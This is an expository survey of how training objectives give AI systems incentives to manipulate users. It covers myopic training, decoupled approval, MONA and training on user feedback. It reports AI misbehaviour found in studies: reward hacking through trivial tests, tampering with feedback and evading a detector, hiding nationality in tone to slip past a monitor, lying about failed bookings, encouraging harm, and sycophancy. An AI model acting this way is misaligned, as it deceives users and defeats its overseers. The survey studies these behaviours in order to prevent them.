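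The most relevant tests measure whether a model changes its mind when a person would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. Only one reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind. Eight models, each playing the original poster, misjudged between 41% and 46% of the replies, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, with an agreement score of 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so averaging several of them wouldn't help much.

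In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 openly available models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 real participants, then showed them the same opinions each participant had seen from other people. The models' changes of belief correlated only weakly with the participants', and 11 of the 12 conformed more to the opinions they saw than people did. A recommender trained on such simulated users would overestimate how easily opinions move. It might then avoid harmless posts if it were penalised for causing unusual shifts, or attempt manipulation that fails on real people if it were not.

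In *HorizonBench*, models struggle even to recognise that a preference has changed. In its simulated six-month conversations, a user mentions a life event but not the new preference that follows from it. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8% of questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points for two of the newest models. A recommender with this weakness would hold users to outdated preferences even if it had no incentive to do so.

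Newer simulators try to represent change explicitly. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, each simulated user has a fixed profile drawn from real history and a second profile that changes with what the system shows. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each user three hidden states that evolve over time, and calibrates the simulated behaviour to real logs. This resembles the 2022 hidden-state model, with a more realistic simulated user. The designers still defined the hidden states, and matching the logs doesn't show that real users have them.

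Simulators can also mix up parts of the user that an objective needs to keep separate. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) finds that a setting meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also changes what the user appears to like, which distorts satisfaction scores. Farquhar and colleagues classed loyalty as robust state and preferences as delicate state. A designer who similarly classed activity as robust and preferences as delicate couldn't hold one fixed in such a simulator while varying the other.

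A platform could test any of these models directly, though no one appears to have done so. It would train the model on logs from users with the ordinary feed, predict how the preferences of users with a random feed would differ, and compare the prediction with a survey of both groups. Kalra's experiment had the random feed and the survey, but it found no change in political attitudes for a model to predict. The test would need to measure something that feeds do change, such as the political priorities that shifted in the experiment on X.

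## Short horizons and approval-based training as alternatives

Path-specific objectives and penalties for unusual shifts both require an estimate of how a user would have developed without the system. A simpler option, which needs no such estimate, is to shorten the horizon so that the system gets no reward for later clicks. In the two-day toy case, a myopic system shows the ordinary post.

### What a shorter horizon changes

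Researchers have given conflicting advice about horizons. Some want to keep recommenders myopic, others have described one-step systems that influence people, and researchers at YouTube explored longer horizons to reduce clickbait. In their paper on the dynamic-reward decision process, Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of shortening the horizon.

A short horizon limits the kinds of influence a system can learn. If it takes five conversations to talk someone out of a belief, a system that adds up rewards over only three can't learn to do it for the reward at the end. It could still carry out all five conversations if each one happened to be rewarded separately.

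A short horizon also makes influence less likely to raise the total score, because influence tends to lower scores at first. Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, scores the first conspiracy at −100 and each later one at 100, while doing nothing scores 10 per step. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that maximises real-time scores starts to convert him when its horizon reaches three steps.

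Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this example to cases where a person has two possible reward functions, one particular action switches them from the first to the second, and nothing can switch them back. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the switch than any policy could earn without it, then for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the switch. This is because any reward lost by switching is lost once, while the gain recurs at every step. If changing a user loses ten clicks but then gains a hundredth of a click per day, the gain offsets the loss after a thousand days.

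The theorem applies to the undiscounted sum of rewards. With a discount factor below 1, the later gains from influence have a finite total, which may be less than the reward given up at the start. Discounting can therefore protect users from influence that gives up a lot of reward early and regains it slowly, but not from influence that gives up little and raises reward quickly.

A drawback of short horizons is that they hide the long-run harm of influence. Suppose a user who trusts a platform clicks on clickbait with probability 0.7 and on news with probability 0.5. One piece of clickbait leaves the user permanently disillusioned, and the probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.2. A one-step system shows clickbait every day, because both trusting and disillusioned users click on it more than on news. Over ten days it gets 3.4 expected clicks, while showing only news would get 5.0. A system that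 plans for all ten days shows news for nine days and clickbait on the last, and gets 5.2.

The one-step objective creates an incentive for influence under Carroll and colleagues' broad definition, because its only optimal policy disillusions the user. It doesn't create an instrumental control incentive over the user's trust, because losing that trust is a side effect that reduces the platform's clicks. But a one-step system can have an instrumental control incentive if the user changes before responding. For example, a headline can get a click by making the reader anxious, all within a single step.

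It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic, because training can favour influencing users even when no network plans ahead. This happened in the simulation where context-swapping was meant to fix the problem.

### Feedback on an action the system did not take

A system that maximises only its immediate reward ignores long-term consequences, good as well as bad. Approval-based training restores some foresight by having an overseer rate each action by how well it is likely to turn out overall. The system then maximises only the rating of its current action.

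This gives the system a reason to interfere with the ratings. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied. It could learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings. Their remedy, decoupled approval, separates the action that affects the world from the action that receives feedback:

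1. The system draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It takes one of them and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the query.
3. It makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the rating.

Suppose the system can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the overseer is giving. With ordinary feedback, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the system learns to tamper. With decoupled feedback, if the system is equally likely to take either action, tampering adds an average of 5 to the rating of whichever action the overseer is asked about. Working then gets 6 and tampering gets 5, so the system learns to work.

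Write δ for the deserved rating of query *k* in state *s*, and *c* for the amount that tampering adds. The average change to the policy is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)]$$

The two factors in the second term separate because the system draws the query independently of its action. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the queries must add up to one, so only the deserved ratings are left.

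The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all queries equally, as a compliment that puts the user in a good mood might. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the ratings of queries about those same actions. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to the ratings of queries about tampering, and the system tampers with probability *p*. A query about tampering then gets an average rating of 10*p*, compared with 1 for a query about working, so training favours tampering once *p* exceeds 0.1. Below that level, training still favours working, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the method may still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

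This is a serious weakness for recommenders. A polarising post makes people like polarising posts in particular, so its effect on later ratings is much closer to self-aggrandizement than to a general improvement in mood.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

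| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

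Most of the improvement came from switching to one-step approval, and decoupling removed about half or more of the remaining tampering. The last row suggests that accidental contact with the blocks produces a rate of roughly 6%. The penalty failed because the agent evaded the detector by moving each block a little at a time.

The overseer in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so its ratings were about as good as ratings can be. A person would do worse at rating actions the system never took, because they would have to imagine the consequences.

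### MONA

Sebastian Farquhar, who led the work on path-specific objectives, and other researchers at Google DeepMind later developed a related method, described in *MONA*. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the system chooses the action with the highest

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The forecast can come from a person, a written rule or another model, but it must not depend on seeing what the action led to.

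In the toy case, suppose the overseer refuses to count clicks gained by strengthening the user's opinions, and so expects 0.5 clicks on the second day after either post. The ordinary post then scores 1.0 and the polarising post 0.9, as they do under the path-specific objective. If the overseer instead forecasts the actual clicks, the polarising post scores 1.2 and the system shows it. The method therefore needs no counterfactual user, but it does need an overseer who decides which later benefits should count. A theorem in the paper confirms that forecasting the reward too accurately is dangerous, because with perfect forecasts MONA finds the same optimal policy as ordinary reinforcement learning.

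Later rewards are not part of the current score, so no path runs from the action through later states to the score. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive over those states. It still has an instrumental control incentive over the current approval, and could raise its score by making the overseer think an action will turn out well.

The researchers tested MONA in three environments where an agent can get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, but only by combining several steps. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two-step tasks.

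In the programming task, the model writes tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. The first reward depends on whether the tests are correct, not on whether they cover the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

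In the loan task, the model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then uses the summary to accept or reject the application. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the right answer every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so a model that doesn't use nationality can average at most 0.4, which is about what the MONA model scored. The ordinary learner scored higher by describing English applicants in a more negative tone than Welsh ones, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary learner's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

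The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from the released data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

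None of these tasks involves changing a person, but a variant of the loan task comes close. In this variant, an observed outcome replaced the overseer's forecast. A second model with fixed weights read each summary and made the decision, and the first model received the result as its approval. The first model soon learned to sway the second with the tone of its summaries, although it still optimised one step at a time. A recommender whose "approval" came from users' later behaviour could learn to sway them in the same way.

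Approval also has to be informative. The Camera Dropbox overseer knew the value of every position under the intended policy. Heath replaced this overseer with a model that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the poor performance may be due more to short training than to learned approval.

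MONA gives up strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. The paper's example is the 37th move the Go program AlphaGo made in its second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players first took for a blunder. Partly because of this limitation, the researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise better monitoring instead. They also say MONA can't prevent sycophancy, where an assistant tells users what they want to hear, because a single flattering reply can earn a high rating on its own.

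### Assistants that learn from their users' ratings

Developers commonly train chat assistants on people's ratings of their replies. People read a reply before rating it, so the reply can change the standard they judge it by. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring every step by the person's *final* preferences. In Bob's case, this scoring makes even a one-step system manipulative, because showing him a conspiracy earns 100 from converted Bob, while doing nothing earns 10 from natural Bob.

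In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a language model learns from user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models in conversations of one or two turns. These models also gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model toward the replies that the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked.

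The model learned different behaviour in each of four settings:

- With users who wanted support for drug use, theft or violence, it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
- With users who were undecided about something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead.
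- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user's apparent views, however extreme.

These users were an easy target because the researchers had designed their feedback to reward such replies. In a more informative experiment, most users were sensible. Only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Encouraging harm in every conversation would have pleased the 2% and annoyed everyone else. But the users' descriptions of themselves gave the model enough information to tell them apart, so it could get good ratings from the 2% without losing ratings from the others.

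Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training mix. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

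Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, so a developer who relied on them would often have missed the harm. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the model much safer with vulnerable users.

The study did not involve real users, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward a reply that harms them. But it shows that shortening the horizon is not enough for assistants, since the harmful replies appeared within one or two turns. Longer conversations might be worse, but exploratory runs of up to ten turns were too unstable to show a significant increase.

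### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had a similar problem. The new version, which was out by 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

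The episode shows that users can give high ratings to a model that its developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI released several changes at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode also does not show that the model learned to change people, since a sycophantic model can earn good ratings just by agreeing with what users already believe.

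OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help where flattery disappoints people later, as clickbait does. But Theorem 1 is a reason for caution, because a longer horizon also increases the reward for making users easier to satisfy. In its later account, OpenAI relied more on testing. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour even when user metrics look good.

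### Feedback after simulated consequences

A developer can wait to ask for a rating until the user has seen how the advice turned out, rather than asking straight after the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates that wait. A chatbot advises a shopper, a language model predicts what the shopper buys and whether it meets their needs, and the rating comes afterwards. The simulator works out the facts about the product without relying on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

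They trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on these hindsight ratings. A language model gave both kinds of ratings. Then 200 people used the chatbots to shop for products with a required feature, such as 8K resolution. Utility was −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the best price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
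|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their ratings at that point did not reveal that one was misleading them. On average, people would have done better to buy nothing than to follow the misleading chatbot's advice.

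Hindsight works here because the shopper's goal stays fixed and the product either has the feature or doesn't, so later facts can correct a false belief. It would not help with a changed preference, because Bob, once converted to his conspiracy theories, would give them the highest rating in hindsight.

*MONA* objects to hindsight feedback for another reason. When ratings depend on simulated outcomes, a system can raise its ratings by influencing whoever acts in the simulation, as the loan model did with the second decision-maker. Liang and colleagues didn't see this in short shopping conversations, and their results are good evidence for hindsight feedback there. The objection is more worrying for a capable system that gives advice over months, because the outcomes would depend on many decisions that the system had influenced.

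### Path-specific objectives against deception

The false booking confirmation also shows how a path-specific objective could apply to an assistant. The lie earns a good rating only because the user believes it. If the designers treat the user's belief about the booking as delicate state, and score the assistant as if the user believed what a plain error message would have led them to believe, lying no longer raises the score through that belief.

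Ward and colleagues developed this idea in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Because deception has to be intentional, an objective that excludes effects through that person's belief removes the reason to deceive. In one example, a weak army would rather retreat but holds its position so that the enemy will think it is strong and not attack. If the army's score excludes effects through the enemy's belief, the army gains nothing by bluffing and retreats.

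This approach reportedly reduced deception in reinforcement learning agents and in language models whose goal was to be evaluated as truthful. An assistant can still mislead people as a side effect, for example when a misleading answer scores well because of its style.

*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a counterfactual to the assistant's beliefs rather than the user's. Language models often agree with a confident user, or overstate their certainty when pushed, even when their internal belief has not changed. The method compares the model's answer with the one it would have given without the pressure, and adjusts the model's internal activity toward the unpressured answer. A model trained only to resist pressure also resisted unfamiliar kinds of pressure, but it almost stopped responding to genuine evidence. The method is therefore meant to block the effect of pressure while preserving the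 effect of evidence. This counterfactual is far easier to obtain than one for a user's beliefs, because developers can rerun the same model without the pressure.

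## Legitimate help that these objectives leave unrewarded or forbid

Teachers, therapists and good advisers do much of their work by changing people. A student who learns algebra, or a patient who stops treating every setback as a disaster, responds differently to what comes next. A system that helps in this way earns higher scores later because it changed the user, and the objectives in the previous sections either withhold or offset those gains.

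### A tutor with three sessions

Suppose a learner rates each of three sessions with a tutoring system, and the system's score is the sum of the ratings. If the tutor gives quizzes every time, the learner rates each session 2, for a total of 6. If it instead spends the first session on foundations, the learner finds that session dull and rates it 1, but then understands the next two and rates them 4 each, for a total of 9. A tutor that maximises the sum of real ratings teaches the foundations.

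A path-specific objective that treats the learner's state as delicate scores every session as if the learner had never taken the first lesson. Without the foundations, the later lessons are as dull as the first, so each session scores 1 for a total of 3, and the tutor chooses quizzes instead.

If the learner had picked up the foundations from a textbook before the first session, a later lesson would score 4 and a quiz 2, so the same tutor would teach the lesson. The objective rewards the tutor for using the learner's understanding but not for producing it. Similarly, the agent in the barging example takes the short path once the person is in the river but gains nothing by pushing them in.

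A myopic tutor would also choose quizzes, because a quiz earns 2 immediately and the first lesson earns 1. Approval-based training could produce a tutor that teaches if the overseer can see the first lesson's later value and is willing to count it.

### No credit, a cost or a prohibition

Designers can treat influence on users in three ways. A path-specific objective gives the system no credit for it. A penalty, such as the one on unusual preference shifts, subtracts from the system's reward when it influences users. A constraint prohibits influence, so the system may choose only policies that leave the person as they would have been without that influence.

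To see the differences more easily, suppose the tutor can also give lively lessons that cover the same material. A learner without the foundations rates a lively lesson at 3, and a learner who has them rates it at 4, so the real total is 3 + 4 + 4 = 11. For the penalty, the table uses the weights from Carroll and colleagues' experiments on preference shifts. One third of the score comes from the actual learner's ratings, and two thirds from the ratings an untaught learner would have given the same sessions.

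| Treatment of influence | Quizzes | Foundations first | Lively lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| No credit | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Cost | 6 | 5 | 9.7 |
| Prohibition | 6 | forbidden | forbidden |

When lively lessons are available, both the no-credit tutor and the penalised tutor choose them, and the learner learns the foundations as a side effect. Prohibition also rules out these lessons, and it permits quizzes only if they teach the learner nothing. If quizzes would teach the learner something, the tutor has to do nothing.

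With a smaller penalty, the tutor would teach even without lively lessons. If *w* is the share of the score that comes from the untaught learner, foundations score 9 − 6*w*, which beats the quizzes' 6 whenever *w* is below one half. But the same penalty would also allow harmful influence that scores equally well. A series of conspiracy videos with ratings of 1, 4 and 4 would produce the same scores as the lessons. Raising the penalty enough to stop the videos would therefore also stop the teaching, in addition to causing the loss of engagement measured in the simulation.

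### Counting knowledge as robust state

An obvious fix is to classify the learner's knowledge as robust state and only their values and tastes as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for states that are hard to write a reward for, and knowledge is not one of them, because a tutor's designers can easily rank understanding above confusion. The later lessons then score 4 again, and the tutor teaches the foundations.

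This works if the later lessons please the learner only because they now make sense. But learning a subject also changes how much people care about it. Suppose understanding alone would lead the learner to rate each later lesson 2, and the other 2 points come from an interest in the subject that the first lesson created. With values held fixed, teaching scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the tutor goes back to quizzes. The tutor teaches only if understanding alone raises the later ratings above 2.5. To measure that effect, designers would need ratings from learners who understand the subject but remain indifferent to it. Such learners may be rare or unusual, like the game players who knew how to use a mace but did not rank it higher.

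Treating beliefs as robust state can also allow influence that designers wanted to exclude, because a system may then choose which facts to tell people according to what raises its score. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that manipulation can consist entirely of true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes.

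Values are also hard to separate from the rest of a person's state of mind. In their paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues note that current methods for learning what people want also pick up their beliefs, biases, moods and appetites. Modelling beliefs separately still requires value judgements. For example, designers could score outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct, but someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct. Modelling beliefs separately also offers little for therapy, because treatment is meant to change a patient's moods and habits of thought.

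### Asking every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues propose two objectives that don't require designers to sort a person's mind into parts. The first, *constrained real-time reward*, is a form of prohibition:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

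The system maximises the person's score at each moment, but only among policies under which the person's reward functions develop as they would if the system did nothing. The rationale is that maximising real-time scores is a plausible goal once the system can't change the reward functions that produce them.

Unlike a frozen baseline, the constraint protects natural change. Converted Bob would lose interest in conspiracies if left alone, so the system has to leave him alone. This avoids preference lock-in. The constraint also avoids the writer's curse, because the assistant may not turn Derek into a poet, but it stops the tutor from teaching. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the objective gives up on helping people develop beyond their natural course, and that in most of their examples the only optimal policy is to do nothing.

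Their other proposal allows influence that nobody would object to. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person, that is, every cognitive state θ that some policy could bring about, scores it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score when θ scores every step. The system picks a passing policy such that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues designed this objective partly for educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which people may build mainly for their beneficial influence.

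In the tutor example, suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and a learner with the foundations still rates each quiz at 2. Three quizzes then score 6 with either version of the learner. Three ordinary lessons score 3 with the untaught learner and 12 with the taught one. Both plans pass the test, and neither scores higher with both versions, so it permits teaching but doesn't require it.

The result changes if the untaught learner dislikes the lessons and rates each one −1. Three lessons then total −3 for that learner and fail the test, although one lesson followed by two quizzes would still pass. Physical training and therapy can also be unpleasant at first, and under this test a person who has experienced only the unpleasant part can veto them.

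Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so in realistic settings the test would often recommend it. The criticism is fair when versions of a person disagree sharply. In other cases the efficiency rule excludes inaction, as in the original tutor example, where both versions of the learner prefer quizzes to nothing. A more serious problem is that even versions of a person the system would never produce have a veto. If a cruel tutor could produce a learner who hated every kind of session, that learner's scores would block a kind tutor who would never produce such a learner. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is very conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, designers might reconsider whether to build the system.

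They also give a reason to doubt that any formula of this kind could do much better. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She dislikes nudges when she is tired but wants them once she has exercised. The scores and transitions are identical to those in Bob's case. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but an objective calculated only from scores and transition probabilities has to treat the two cases alike.

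One reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, so designers should add it. Carroll and colleagues agree that the problem comes partly from an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people as scores. They also warn against assuming that the nudge is right, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left alone. It would help to know what she thinks about her reluctance to exercise.

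### Preferences about preferences

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin of University College London argue for using that kind of information in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They consider path-specific objectives unsatisfactory because a causal diagram doesn't show which changes a user would welcome.

A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. Meta-preferences can also concern future preferences: one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to start liking them. People also care about how their preferences change. They are generally happy for their preferences to change through learning and experience, but object when someone else deliberately changes them without permission.

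Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that a recommender, if it could predict how an item would change a user, ask for the user's consent before showing it. Film classification is a rough precedent, since it warns people about a film's content before they watch it. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, so that they can correct any mistakes. In the tutor example, the learner may expect to find the first lesson dull but still want to become someone who enjoys the later ones. A tutor with this information could count the two ratings of 4.

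A system that asks for informed consent must forecast how the item will change the user, and that forecast is as hard to obtain as the baselines in earlier sections. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then satisfy them. They describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, though a chronic illness can change them, and they leave open how easily a recommender could. Designers could treat meta-preferences as delicate state and score the system by the wishes the user had before it acted. That would remove the incentive to manufacture consent, but the system might keep serving ambitions the user no longer has.

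Even sincere meta-preferences can conflict with what a person asks for later. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have thought it over and changed her mind. Their model can't directly represent preferences about such changes, because its reward functions score events, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this ability.

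Commercial platforms have a further reason to avoid the question, because some users' wishes conflict directly with the platforms' interests. Carroll and colleagues note this conflict in their paper on manipulation, where they suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account.

Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences to limit what a system may do while it tries to improve a person's wellbeing. One limit caps the total conflict over time between the person's different kinds of preference. Another caps how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at the end. The tutor would satisfy the second limit, because a learner who has come to enjoy the subject is glad to have had the dull lesson. But a system that converts Bob would satisfy it too, since Bob is also glad once converted. Kanwal and Tran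 also want limits on influence that guard against manipulation, which requires some account of what manipulation is.

### Judging a change by how it came about

One approach is to judge the process by which people's preferences change rather than the resulting preferences. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

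Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love the music. They end up with the same taste, but only the first person directed the process and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it. Ammann counts someone won over by a stream of recommended jazz videos as an unclear case.

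By this standard, the tutor's influence is legitimate if the learner chose the course and can leave it. Path-specific objectives also distinguish between routes to the same result, so designers could try to apply the standard by keeping the arrows for legitimate routes and removing the others. But a single lesson can inform and flatter a learner at the same time, and it may be impossible to measure the two effects separately. The freedom to stop is also a weak safeguard if the influence removes the desire to stop, as it did for converted Bob, who could close the app whenever he liked.

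Carroll and colleagues approach the question from the other side and review four features that people use to define manipulation:

- **Incentive:** the system scores higher if it influences the person. But a system can also manipulate someone by chance, without an incentive.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as though it were planning how its influence will serve its objective. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure this, but a definition without it would include accidents that happen while a system is exploring.
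- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them. Few people understand how recommenders work, so most recommendations might count as covert.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off. This requires a judgement about which changes are bad, and some apparent manipulation does good, such as changing the default on organ donor forms to increase registrations.

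They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't agree. Ashton also co-wrote the earlier paper with Franklin, which takes the opposite view, that manipulation can work on people who know about it and understand how it works.

A good tutor and a manipulator both have an incentive to change someone and, in the relevant sense, both intend to. If the two differ, it is in covertness and harm, but a path-specific objective removes the incentive they share. Carroll and colleagues raise a related objection to a cautious definition that counts all intentional influence as manipulation. A system that orders maths exercises to improve learning is designed to have an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless if it didn't act on it.

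### Whether counsel and manipulation differ in principle

Recent work on language models still relies on a distinction between reasons and tricks. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), persuasion can work through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in people's judgement to avoid their scrutiny. The distinction is clear enough at the extremes, but other cases are harder to classify. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body give smokers no new information, yet many people wouldn't call them manipulative. The list of plane crashes can mislead even though anyone can check the facts in it.

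The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that there may be no principled distinction between counsel and manipulation. In Byrnes's account, people think of an action as manipulated when they trace it back to someone else's free will instead of the person's own. This treats free will as uncaused, although biology and circumstances shape everyone's desires. The better an AI can predict how each remark will change a listener, the less sense it makes to ask whether the listener's choice was their own. Byrnes adds that whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depends partly on whether they approve of it.

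Byrnes still considers several ways to distinguish counsel from manipulation. One is to penalise any departure from what the person would have wanted without the AI, but this penalises counsel too, because even plain facts can change what someone wants. Another replaces that baseline with an idealised version of the person who has had unlimited time to think in good conditions. An AI would then be counselling someone if it moved them toward that version's conclusions and manipulating them if it moved them away. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but questions whether such reflection has a definite result or would lead most people to the truth, and doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for it.

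A commenter on the essay argues that a natural notion of non-manipulation probably does exist. A general intelligence has to divide problems into smaller ones, and a part working on one small problem could often do better at it by taking over the other parts. The whole would then fail at anything complicated, so any working intelligence must have some way for its parts to cooperate without overwriting one another's goals. The commenter admits that this argument doesn't show how they do this. Byrnes replies that human brains don't consist of such parts, and that people keep the larger goal in mind while they work on a smaller one.

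Even if the commenter is right, the solution might not work for people. The parts of one mind share a goal, which provides a standard for telling a useful correction from a takeover. A learner who is still working out what to care about can't give the tutor such a standard.

Byrnes's argument about free will seems too strong. Every belief has causes, but some causes respond to evidence. A student who accepts a proof would have rejected it had it contained an obvious error, whereas a person drugged into agreement would have agreed either way. The worry about prediction is harder to answer. An AI that can choose from thousands of true and relevant reasons, and predict how a listener will react to each, might lead a careful person to whichever conclusion it favours without bypassing their scrutiny.

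### The case for withholding credit anyway

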